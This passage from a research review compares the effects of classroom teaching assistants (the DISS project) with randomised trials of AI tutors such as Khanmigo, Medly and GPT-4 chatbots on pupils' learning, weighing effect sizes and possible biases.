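The teachers had understandable reasons. One primary teacher with a large mixed class said she could not spend time going over simple addition with a few children when she needed to teach the rest. Peter Blatchford, who led the project, said in Tes's *Teaching assistants impair pupil performance* that it is hardly surprising that children separated from the curriculum do less well in curriculum subjects.

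Having an aide did not always separate a pupil from the teacher. In one secondary lesson, a boy refused to cooperate with his aide, who was becoming frustrated. The teacher sat down with him for a while and the aide went round helping everyone else, so having an aide in the room gave the pupil who most needed the teacher more of the teacher's time.

### Aides who hear the lesson when the pupils do

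Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed had received no training in working with aides, and the same share had no set time to plan with them or hear how a lesson had gone. Teachers and aides typically exchanged a few words between classes.

The researchers looked more closely at 18 schools. When staff there described how well prepared aides were for a lesson, about three-quarters of the descriptions indicated little or no guidance. One primary aide received the teacher's weekly plan, but it didn't explain what she was supposed to do while the class worked. Another said she watched the teacher write on the board and frantically tried to think of other ways to explain the material to the pupil next to her.

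Some aides prepared anyway, in their own time. There was evidence that 14 of the 18 schools relied on this goodwill, and only half of those 14 gave aides extra pay or time off in return.

In a project at two primary schools, teachers filled in a sheet at the start of the week with what the aide would do in each session and with whom, and the aide added notes on how the pupils had managed. Teachers and aides both liked the sheet, but the project didn't measure whether it helped pupils learn more.

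Lack of preparation matters because aides had to adapt the work for weaker pupils. In about nine out of ten classroom observations, low-attaining pupils had the same worksheet as everyone else, and the aide broke it into steps or reworded it. This requires knowing the subject and the purpose of the task. An aide who has only just heard the explanation is poorly equipped to do this, even if she knows the child well.

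### How aides and teachers talk to pupils

The researchers recorded teachers and aides at the same time in 16 English and maths lessons to compare how they taught. Teachers and aides approached the same topic quite differently.

In one maths lesson, a teacher asked a pupil to round a number to the nearest ten and to think about how many zeros the answer would need, which left the pupil to find the answer. An aide helping a girl with the same topic asked her to round 111 to the nearest ten. When the girl got it wrong, the aide told her to ignore the hundred, look at the eleven and decide whether it should become ten or twenty. The aide then answered that it was closer to ten, making 110, and asked whether the girl understood. Later it became clear that she didn't. The aide told her to be honest about it, explained another example, and again asked only whether she understood.

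The counts suggest that this was typical. All the figures are totals for the 16 lessons.

| | Teachers | Aides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 254 | 339 |
| Prompts that supplied the answer | 29 (11%) | 208 (61%) |
| Questions | 912 | 542 |
| Open questions | 194 (21%) | 37 (7%) |
| Remarks unrelated to the lesson | 21 | 83 |

Thirteen of the teachers told pupils what the lesson was about, but none of the aides did. When a pupil asked one aide what they would be learning, she said that she didn't know but that they would start with a game. Nine aides explained a concept, and five of them got at least part of it wrong. One implied that seven was not a whole number but ten was.

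Blatchford and colleagues also conclude that teachers' feedback was more about learning and aides' more about finishing the task. The totals hardly support this, since 70% of teachers' feedback and 64% of aides' concerned learning. The difference in prompts is much larger and more convincing.

Even that comparison is not entirely fair, because the teachers were mostly talking to the whole class while the aides were helping its weakest pupils. A teacher who spent the lesson beside the same girl might also have supplied more answers, though this difference in roles would not explain the mistakes. The sample was also small, only four of the lessons were in primary schools, and the person coding the transcripts could easily tell which ones came from aides.

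Aides often supplied answers out of kindness, or because the class was moving on. One secondary school aide sat beside a boy who read very poorly and whispered each difficult word before he reached it, so that his classmates would not laugh at him. He seemed to read fluently, and the teacher would have misjudged his ability if the aide had not explained afterwards that he had struggled.

### Lost independence, lost knowledge and untrained work

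The observations point to three problems, each of which can occur without the others. Pupils may become less able to work alone, teachers may lose touch with some of their pupils, and aides may take on work they haven't been trained to do. Critics of aides often speak more broadly of dependence or deskilling.

Concern about pupils' independence is older than DISS. In 1997 the American researcher Michael Giangreco and three co-authors studied aides who worked closely with disabled pupils. Blatchford and colleagues cite this work among studies suggesting that pupils can come to rely on an aide and become less willing to work alone. In the English and Welsh classrooms, some pupils looked to the aide for approval before putting up a hand. Others stopped listening to the teacher, perhaps because they expected the aide to repeat everything. One primary aide said that many pupils could do the work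 with her but not in a test.

In the project's own survey, however, teachers rated how pupils' attitudes had changed over the year, and Year 9 pupils with a lot of support were about eight times as likely as those with little to be rated more independent. There were no significant effects in Years 2 and 6. Teachers may have been judging how confidently pupils worked with an aide nearby, rather than how they would manage in an exam. Pupils who started the year unable to do anything alone also had more room to improve. The evidence that aides make pupils dependent is therefore mixed. A test taken without help would be better evidence than a rating, and the later experiments on chatbots use such tests.

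There is better evidence that teachers lost track of how pupils supported by aides were doing. One primary aide planned and taught reading and maths sessions, marked the work and filed it in folders, which were kept in a box in a cupboard. She had rarely known a teacher to look at them. She couldn't tell whether the pupils were making progress in class, so she went over the same sums week after week. The teacher said she trusted the aide and had no time to work out what those children hadn't learned.

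Teachers often didn't realise how little information reached them. All 14 teachers asked said they used what support staff told them about pupils when planning lessons, but only 13 of the 24 support staff asked agreed.

Responsibility can move to the aide along with this knowledge. Blatchford and colleagues cite Giangreco's argument that nobody would accept aides routinely teaching children without SEN in place of teachers. DISS shows that teachers knew less about particular children, which is a loss even if their teaching skills are unchanged. It did not test whether teachers became worse at teaching weak pupils in general, so it is not evidence of deskilling in the usual sense.

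Finally, aides did work they had not been trained for. Some planned whole lessons while the teacher was out of class, and two who shared this job chose tasks such as drawing and colouring to keep the children occupied. Others assessed pupils and decided when to move them on. Few schools had a clear policy on this work. One exception was a primary school whose head let an aide with weak spelling tick answers and add her initials, but not write comments. The aides had never learned the skills they needed, rather than having lost them, and training could fix that.

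However well an AI assistant explains the work, a teacher could still lose touch with a pupil who spends the morning with it, especially if its reports look so complete that the teacher sees no reason to check them.

### Were the supported pupils already falling behind?

The negative results might arise because schools give support to pupils who would make slow progress anyway. Blatchford and colleagues reply that they adjusted for the main reasons for giving support, especially earlier attainment and special educational needs. An unmeasured factor could explain the result only if it affected both a pupil's progress and the school's decision to provide an aide, even after accounting for everything they had measured. They also point out that the result appeared in two separate cohorts.

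If pupils received more support because they fell behind during the year, as one version of the objection holds, adjusting for changes in support should shrink the association. Teachers of the second cohort reported whether each pupil's support in English had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and adjusting for these reports made little difference.

That test can't detect a school that expected a pupil to struggle and provided an aide from September. Suppose Ann and Ben both scored 15 points in last summer's test, but Ann had a good day and her true level was 13, while Ben had a bad day and his was 17. Their teacher knows this from their classwork and gives Ann an aide. Both then improve by 3 points, and the next test measures them accurately, at 16 and 20. Ann appears to have progressed 4 points less than Ben, although the aide made no difference. Most errors would be smaller than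 this, and the adjustment for SEN would remove part of the bias, but most of the gaps that need explaining in the second cohort are only about two points.

Some of the project's own results suggest that such a bias was at work:

- In Year 9 English, pupils with support for no more than 10% of the time were 2.4 points behind those with none, while pupils with support for more than half the time were only 1.7 points behind. If time with an aide did the damage, a little of it should not do as much as a lot.
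- Also in Year 9, pupils who had little or no support themselves made less progress in classes where many others had it. They were behind by 1.7 points in English, 1.3 in maths and 1.4 in science. It is hard to see how an aide could do as much harm to pupils she barely spoke to as to those she sat beside. Schools probably put more aides in classes that were making slower progress already.
- The project's first analysis found that support improved the attitudes of five- and six-year-olds. When the researchers later adjusted for earlier attainment, the effect disappeared. One missing variable had been enough to create a result.

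Other results fit better with the claim that aides harm pupils. In Year 6 English, the gap grew steadily with the amount of support, from 0.5 points for pupils with a little to 1.7 for those with the most. But pupils who got more support probably also had greater needs, so the same pattern could appear even if aides did no harm.

The Year 9 figures for classmates are also relevant to the common argument that aides free the teacher to help everyone else. Overall, the project found little sign that the rest of the class benefited. In Year 2, unsupported pupils did better in science but worse in maths when more of their classmates had support, and in Year 6 there was no clear effect.

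The randomised trials, which avoid this problem, had more favourable results, with little effect in Tennessee and a positive one in Denmark. EEF's *The Impact of Teaching Assistants* also concludes from the research that general classroom support has no effect on average, whereas set programmes have good results. The safer conclusion is that much ordinary support brought no visible benefit, and that the loss of one or two sublevels in England and Wales at least partly reflects which pupils received it. It is still possible that aides there did more harm because schools used them differently.

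### A rival study and an attempted remedy

A year after the final report, Brown and Harris, also at the Institute of Education, reached a much more positive conclusion in *Increased expenditure on Associate Staff in schools and changes in student attainment*. Their study, done for the government's teacher training agency, compared schools instead of pupils. Secondary schools that had taken on more aides, or spent more on them, between 2005 and 2008 improved their GCSE results more. The agency presented this as showing that aides raised attainment.

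Blatchford, Russell and Webster strongly rejected this. They objected that the sample was small and weighted towards high-attaining schools, that the statistical links were weak, and that the analysis did not account for other reasons why a school might improve. For example, a school that attracts more pupils may have both more money for staff and better results. These are good objections. The last also applies to DISS, though less strongly, because DISS followed individual pupils and adjusted for many more factors.

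Both studies could be right if aides helped most pupils at the expense of the supported pupils, but the DISS results for classmates make this unlikely as a general explanation.

Researchers can better test whether poor preparation and separation from the teacher hold pupils back by changing those conditions. Between 2010 and 2011, the DISS team worked with ten schools on better ways to use aides, and in 2013 it published a handbook called *Maximising the impact of teaching assistants*. The MITA programme of the same name did not improve reading, which is some evidence against the team's explanation, unless the schools in that trial changed too little of what happened in lessons. In another follow-up study, in 2011–12, the team tracked 40 nine- and ten-year-olds with SEN to see whether they were getting the support specified in their official statements of need. Such a study can show how a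 child's week is divided between adults, but not what the child would have learned if it had been divided differently.

DISS also can't show what would happen if schools had fewer aides. Reform, a British think tank, cited it to support large cuts, and the researchers protested. They had compared pupils who got more support with pupils who got less, in schools with their existing staff. If the aides left, teachers would have to deal with more disruption and do more of the work themselves, and the weakest pupils might not get the attention the aides had given them.

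## Randomised trials that gave pupils an AI tutor

Schools took up AI tutors faster than researchers could test them. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated Stanford University's review of the research, which draws on a collection of 1,686 papers. They counted only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Most of the new studies of tools for learners tested university students. Five took place in American schools, but only two were randomised trials, and one of those had 58 pupils. The reviewers found that nobody had yet shown whether gains from AI last.

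A few larger trials fill some of these gaps, and several appeared after the review's cut-off in June. As with aides, the results depend partly on what the AI tutor replaced. Depending on the trial, this was other remedial work, revising alone, an ordinary lesson or talking to a human tutor.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report on what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in state schools. The trial tested Khanmigo, which the American non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023 and built into its practice website. It ran from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools, with pupils aged about 11 to 14, in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

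The pupils were behind in maths and already had a remedial session every day. A specialist or classroom teacher led groups of about four to eight pupils for 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, a lottery picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades continued with their usual remedial work. Khan Academy matched exercises to each pupil's latest maths score. Khanmigo offered hints and questions but withheld answers, because its designers feared that pupils would let it do the exercises for them. Bastani and others have since found that pupils who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam.

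Both groups attended 94% of their sessions. Pupils offered Khanmigo spent about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, which replaced small-group teaching, worksheets or other practice software but no ordinary maths lessons. This use of Khanmigo resembles a set programme more than general classroom help, so the trial mainly tests the second forecast, that such programmes work but lose some of their effect at scale.

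Being offered the programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year when both years are combined, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.13 SD. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second. Pupils practised for nearly twice as long in the second year (10.8 hours compared with 5.7), which may explain the larger effect, though the difference could also be due to chance.

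These averages include pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. The researchers kept them in the analysis because leaving them out would have removed some of the pupils who had improved most. In the second year, pupils in the Khanmigo group were in remedial sessions for only about 61% of their time in the study. Dividing 0.084 SD, the unrounded second-year effect, by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of active use. This estimate is too high if pupils kept benefiting from the programme after they left the sessions.

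Khan Academy prefers the higher figure and rightly points out that many comparison pupils were using other software. Only four of the 18 schools had comparison classes that used no practice software. But 0.06 to 0.08 SD is the better estimate for a district that wants to know what the whole scheme will achieve.

The licence cost about $15 per pupil a year, compared with about $1,200 for the Danish aides. The $15 excludes the pay of the adults who ran the sessions, because the district was already paying them. The trial measured results with the same test that Khan Academy used to choose exercises, which may have favoured its pupils. Results from Tennessee's state test, which has no link to the website, are still to come.

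### Whether the chatbot added anything to the practice

*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026), an article on the education news site The Hechinger Report, described the trial as finding no extra benefit from AI. The trial couldn't test this directly because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with an earlier estimate of the gain from an hour of practice on Khan Academy alone, which was 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the most productive classrooms.

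At those rates, the 10.8 hours of practice in the second year would have raised scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD without any AI, and the measured effect was 0.08 SD. Pupils in the programme who mastered more skills made more progress, but the number of chats with Khanmigo predicted no additional progress. The practice can therefore explain the whole gain, though the chatbot may have made a small contribution.

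A second experiment in the same district did isolate the effect of the AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 pupils during a single maths lesson in March 2026. When pupils logged in to NUMI, a practice program, the program randomly set whether they would have an AI tutor and whether they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. All the pupils gave up the same lesson, so the only thing the AI could displace was some of the practice.

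The AI displaced a little practice in the opening exercise, where pupils who had it completed about one question fewer because they spent longer on each. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get their next attempt right. On a short test a week later, pupils who had both the AI and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher on a question type they had practised than pupils who had only the rule. This gain was borderline statistically significant, and pupils who had not practised the matching question type showed no gain on it.

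The rule may have made the AI more useful by making copying pointless, since a pupil who got one answer from the tutor still had to solve the next question. On its own, the rule increased the share of pupils who got three questions in a row right by 29 percentage points, but it did not clearly improve results on the test a week later, so pupils can apparently satisfy such a rule without remembering much.

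The result fits the first forecast, that adding a helper without other changes does little for average learning. However, pupils used the tutor for only one lesson, and it did help them recover from mistakes.

A five-month trial in Taiwan by Walker and colleagues suggests that software can help pupils more by choosing the right exercises than by discussing them. All 770 high school pupils had the same AI tutor for a programming course. For some, the program chose each exercise based on how they were working, while the others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on an unaided test. Matching the work to the pupil also mattered in the trials of aides.

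### Pupils who don't ask for help

In the second year, 96% of the Tennessee pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but few used it regularly. The median pupil contacted it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Pupils therefore spent most of their 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy working without the tutor. The time spent with the helper, *h* in the earlier formula, was much shorter for the chatbot than for the website.

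Only about one in seven of the pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were minimal replies, such as "idk", or requests for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with maths. The bare answers may not be a bad sign, because pupils tend to give short replies to short questions.

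Making the tutor more prominent didn't obviously help. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically when an exercise loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 90 American programming students in which a tutor that offered hints unprompted did no better than one that gave them only on request. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to be more active throughout practice, but the change came too late for the Tennessee trial.

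Younger children may not even log in. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5, one in after-school programmes and the other during the school day. All the pupils were supposed to use the tutor for at least two half-hour sessions a week. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a human helper in a group of two to five.

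The helpers were after-school staff in one trial and middle school pupils in the other. They began with a ten-minute chat about how things were going, supervised 15 minutes on the program, and ended with a short reflection. They didn't teach reading. The table shows how much the program was used in each trial.

| | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Pupils working alone who never used the program | 39% | 47% |
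| Average weekly use when working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a human helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Extra use over the whole trial | 22 minutes | 98 minutes |

Pupils with a helper were no more likely to use the AI program at least once, but they used it more, even though their sessions allowed only half as much time for it. They read 71% more stories in the after-school trial and 80% more in the other trial. Their reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising after so little extra practice. The provider says pupils typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

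Both groups had the AI tutor, so these trials measure what a human adds to it and can't show what the tutor adds to teaching. They are relevant to the second forecast because they show that even a good programme can fail if nobody makes sure that pupils start their sessions. This can happen even though an AI tutor, unlike the American kindergarten aides, has no other duties.

Among pupils working alone, high achievers were more likely to use the program and pupils receiving special education were less likely to. Schools hire most of their aides for the pupils who used it least. This is a problem for the British government, which plans to introduce AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, according to *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026).

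### More use in Arizona, and what it proves

Pupils used a maths tutor called Goblins more often. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, got access to it in 2025–26. Half of them solved at least two problems a week with it. By the end of the year, these pupils scored 0.11 SD higher in maths than similar pupils who had used it less or not at all.

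This was not a randomised trial, so differences in how keen pupils were may explain some of the gap. Teachers also decided who should use Goblins. Some gave it to struggling pupils, some to the whole class, and others ignored it. Time on Goblins could therefore have replaced different activities in different classrooms, including time with the teacher.

Even if Goblins caused the whole difference and the other half of the pupils gained nothing, the average gain across everyone offered it would be about 0.055 SD (half of 0.11), close to the effect of being offered Khanmigo. The Arizona result is therefore no reason to expect a larger effect from an AI tutor than the Tennessee trial found.

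Goblins may still show how to get pupils to start using an AI tutor. Teachers assigned the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in Spanish if they preferred. Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks these features helped attract pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. But only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem", because only about one pupil in twenty typically uses educational software as much as its makers recommend.

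A randomised trial gives better evidence that a chatbot's design can change how much work pupils do. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) tested two chatbots with 2,440 secondary pupils. Being assigned a chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised completion of the course modules by 9.7 percentage points, while being assigned a generic one lowered it by 5.0 points. The generic chatbot may have displaced some coursework. The tailored one raised scores on an immediate test by 0.06 SD, within the range of zero to 0.1 SD that the first forecast drew from trials of aides.

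### Trials in which AI replaced lessons or revision

Larger gains have come from trials in which an AI tutor replaced lessons or private revision. Walker and colleagues summarise an eight-week trial that Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Teachers used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's chatbot Gemini, in half of their maths lessons. Maths scores rose by 0.26 SD.

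The AI displaced ordinary teaching here, but teachers still set the aims and led class discussions, and pupils worked with the AI in pairs. This was a planned programme rather than a tool handed out with few instructions, so the result supports the second forecast and doesn't contradict the first. It also contrasts with the Indian trial in which pupils lost 0.57 SD when a computer program replaced their lessons. The difference may be that the teachers in Sierra Leone built the AI into the lesson, that Gemini taught better than the older software, or both.

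Stronger pupils gained more in Sierra Leone, whereas the weakest gained most from the Indian aides who taught basic skills. This may be because pupils need to read well and know what to ask to learn from a chatbot. If so, an AI tutor could widen gaps in attainment even if every pupil uses it. The scores don't measure whether weaker pupils also lost contact with their teacher, which is the third forecast.

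Another African trial, in eleven Ghanaian schools, tested a maths tutor called Rori that pupils used on WhatsApp. Oreopoulos and Low report gains of about 0.36 SD from two sessions a week at school. As with the aides in India and Ghana, weak ordinary lessons may have left pupils more room to improve.

In England, an AI tutor did well when it replaced pupils' own revision. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, which gives pupils GCSE science questions to practise and marks their answers by the exam boards' criteria. A lottery assigned some pupils to use Medly for about half an hour a week for four weeks. The others had the same time to revise the same topic however they liked. Teachers had already taught the material, so Medly did not replace any new teaching.

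Pupils offered Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the others. The difference is 0.33 SD (uncertainty range 0.18 to 0.48), and disadvantaged pupils gained about as much as the rest. In the earlier formula, *s* (the share of the helper's time that replaced the teacher) was close to zero, and pupils learned more per minute with Medly than working alone.

Two hours with Medly produced four times the effect of nearly eleven hours on Khan Academy in the Khanmigo trial, or more than twenty times as much per hour. Most of this difference probably comes from the tests. Medly pupils spent two hours on a single topic, such as electrolysis, and then took a test on it. The Tennessee test covered all of middle school maths, so a few hours' practice could change only a small part of the score.

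There are other reasons for caution. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the last, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. An AI program marked the tests, although teachers checked the marks. As with Goblins, pupils who answered more questions did better, but they may simply have been more motivated. The result is promising evidence for a short, well-defined programme. Testing the second forecast, that the effect shrinks at scale, would require a much larger trial with a broader test.

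### AI tutors compared with human tutors

The trial by Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi shows what an AI tutor can do when pupils use it. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, worked through maths exercises online. When a pupil got the opening question of a unit wrong, the website started the help automatically. Some pupils received a written hint, while others entered a text chat with a human tutor or a human-supervised AI tutor. Time with the AI tutor therefore replaced time with a human tutor or a written hint, not the class teacher's lesson.

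The 17 supervising tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's 3,617 drafts with at most a character or two changed. In a later check, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The table gives the results from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

| Pupils who... | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
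| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the opening question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Only the last row measures learning on a new problem. There, the AI's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to 12.4, so it could be due to chance. Its advantage over written hints was much clearer. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt the first forecast.

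About 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had become frustrated or had already understood. Another 20% changed the tone, for example by removing emojis or greeting a pupil whom the tutor had met before. An unsupervised AI might have lost some of these pupils' attention, so human judgement can matter a great deal even when the approval rate is high. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes plans for a year-long trial in two American school districts.

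A Cambridge study also compared an AI tutor with human tutors, and the humans did better. The University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 150 students at an English sixth form college worked on eight difficult maths questions. *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), in the Chinese science newspaper 中国科学报, reports that a lottery assigned the students to Khan Academy's AI tutor, one-to-one help from a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints rather than answers.

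Students with a teacher solved the most problems. Afterwards, 5.8% of them felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI and 32% of those with the search engine. After the second of two 20-minute rounds, however, students with the AI reported more effort than those with a teacher. The groups did not differ in their willingness to take on hard problems afterwards.

The study took place in one college and lasted less than an hour, so it can't measure lasting learning. It compares the benefit of a minute with each helper, not the effect of a school buying one. Its result on that comparison differs from the LearnLM trial's. Human supervision may explain the difference, since tutors adjusted LearnLM's questions when pupils lost patience.

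The lower stress with AI than with a search engine is a benefit in itself, but it is not evidence of learning. Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoyed working with AI more even when they learned no more from it. Pupils' opinions may be as poor a guide to results as the staff relief described in the fifth forecast.

### An AI assistant for whole classes at Maryland

The trial most similar to adding an aide to an ordinary class took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, before the university offered its own AI study assistant to all 40,000 students. The university chose 15 of 30 instructors by lottery to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. As in Project STAR, the main change was that a class had an extra helper.

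*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports results for 2,379 students. Compared with other classes in the same course, classes with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 SD lower and 0.90 SD less activity on the course website, where students find their materials and assignments. First-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, appeared to lose most.

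The researchers suggest that the assistant reduced students' engagement with existing learning activities, which would mean that it displaced coursework rather than a teacher. That is hard to believe because just 15% of students in the study used the assistant, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*.

If the assistant affected only the students who used it, it lowered their grades by about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to below the 1st. The 15% may be a share of a group that includes students who never had access, but even if 30% of those offered the assistant used it, the implied loss is more than 1.2 SD. An optional study tool is unlikely to lower grades that much. The drop in activity on the course website is also too large for a small group of users to explain easily.

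Something else must therefore explain much of the result. Instructors who knew that students had an assistant may have put less effort into the course website or answered fewer questions themselves, which would be another case of a helper leading the teacher to do less. Chance could also explain it, since with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could shift average grades considerably.

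The summary of the October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the within-course figure for grades. In the newer version, Liu and colleagues add that the loss across all courses was 0.29 SD, which is not significant by the usual standard. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, welcomes the trial as badly needed evidence but questions the simple reading of its results.

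On the first forecast, the Maryland trial gives no sign that simply adding an AI assistant to a class raises learning. It is much weaker evidence that adding one causes harm. The trial across 19 universities, in which instructors planned how to use AI before random assignment, had a better result. Maryland's instructors received a tool designed by the university, which in October was still delaying the tool's wider release.

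## Experiments that test pupils after AI help is withdrawn

Several experiments test whether pupils learn from AI or only produce better work with it. One group practises with AI and another without it, then both take the same test unaided.

Comparing practice marks with marks on the unaided test directly checks the fourth forecast, that help aimed at finishing work raises pupils' output more than it improves what they can do without help. If AI raises both sets of marks, pupils have learned from it. If it raises only the practice marks, they have learned no more than they would have without it. If practice marks rise and test marks fall, the AI probably did work that pupils would have learned from doing themselves.

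The design also largely rules out displacement of the teacher. When both groups practise alone for the same length of time, the share *s* in the earlier formula is zero, so the result shows whether a minute with AI (*qH*) is worth more than a minute alone (*qS*).

### A plain chatbot and one that gave hints

The best-known experiment of this kind involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the main results, and an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher first revised a topic on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam, in which every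 problem closely resembled one from the practice. Both counted towards their grades.

The school had placed pupils in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. The first group had only the textbook and their notes. The second also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, with brief instructions to help the pupil solve the problem. The third had the same model with much longer instructions, which drew on material from the school's teachers. These included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, along with directions to ask for the pupil's own work, offer hints and never reveal the full solution.

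| Average score | Textbook and notes only | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with teacher-written hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Unaided exam | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower on the exam than pupils who had never had AI. That relative fall of 17% was a loss of about 5 marks out of 100, or 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.35 SD. In the formula, a minute with the plain chatbot was worth less than a minute working alone. Aides who supply answers may have the same effect, but the English observation study did not test pupils after help was withdrawn.

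The chatbot with hints more than doubled practice marks but made no clear difference to exam marks. It avoided the harm, but pupils using textbooks learned about as much. Both chatbots fit the fourth forecast because they raised output much more than they raised unaided learning.

Pupils did not notice the gap. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those given hints thought they had done better on the exam than they otherwise would have.

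### Copied answers or wrong answers

Bastani and colleagues asked the plain GPT-4 chatbot "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, ten times for each maths problem, and it was right only 51% of the time. The pupils might therefore have done badly on the exam because they had learned faulty methods.

If pupils had learned the chatbot's mistakes, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones it most often got wrong. The chatbot's faulty reasoning lowered their practice marks but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much, although pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught these errors more often than faulty reasoning. Both results suggest that many pupils were just copying.

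The pupils' messages are consistent with these results. Pupils with the plain chatbot mostly asked for the answer or pasted in the question. Pupils with the hint version sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempt.

The trial can't show which feature of the hint version protected pupils. That version withheld answers, but it also had the correct solution and the teachers' notes on likely mistakes, so it differed from the plain chatbot in accuracy as well as teaching style.

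### How far a 2023 model is a guide

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now very old, and current models rarely make mistakes in school maths. If the harm came from pupils copying answers, a more accurate model would not prevent it.

The Turkish trial is good evidence that the plain chatbot of 2023 harmed learning, but weaker evidence that a chatbot that is always right would. The researchers also estimated the effects while allowing for how often the plain chatbot was wrong. On problems it always got right, they estimated that practice marks rose by 36 points out of 100 and exam marks fell by 3.5 points, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

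Later experiments have mostly been more favourable to AI. Contractor and Reyes gathered 14 randomised experiments, besides their own, in which learners used AI for a task and then took an unaided test. On average, AI raised test scores by 0.19 SD (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29). Many of these experiments tested tools designed for teaching, while pupils at home often use an ordinary chatbot. Still, the average is hard to reconcile with a general claim that practising with AI harms learning.

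### Students who used AI to explain and students who had it write

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment did use an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o. American undergraduates had limited time to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Those with access to AI wrote better essays, and they kept most of that advantage a week later without AI.

The experiment also tested students' knowledge, with no help allowed. Students who had been allowed AI earlier scored 0.28 SD higher straight after the session and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Part of the first gain may reflect cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during that test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result is more trustworthy in that respect, though it falls just short of conventional statistical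 significance.

The researchers then read the chat logs and grouped students by how they had used the AI. The table shows the difference between each group and students who had no AI, in standard deviations (SDs). A further 3% of users had only off-topic conversations.

| How students used AI | Share of users | Essay written with AI | Test straight afterwards | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
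|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain the topic | 61% | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| To explain and to write | 27% | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To write | 9% | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the writing produced by far the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. The fourth forecast predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. Students got access to AI by lottery but chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning. Also, only about six students used AI just to write. The experiment therefore shows that access to AI helped these students on average, but only suggests that the benefit depended on how they used it.

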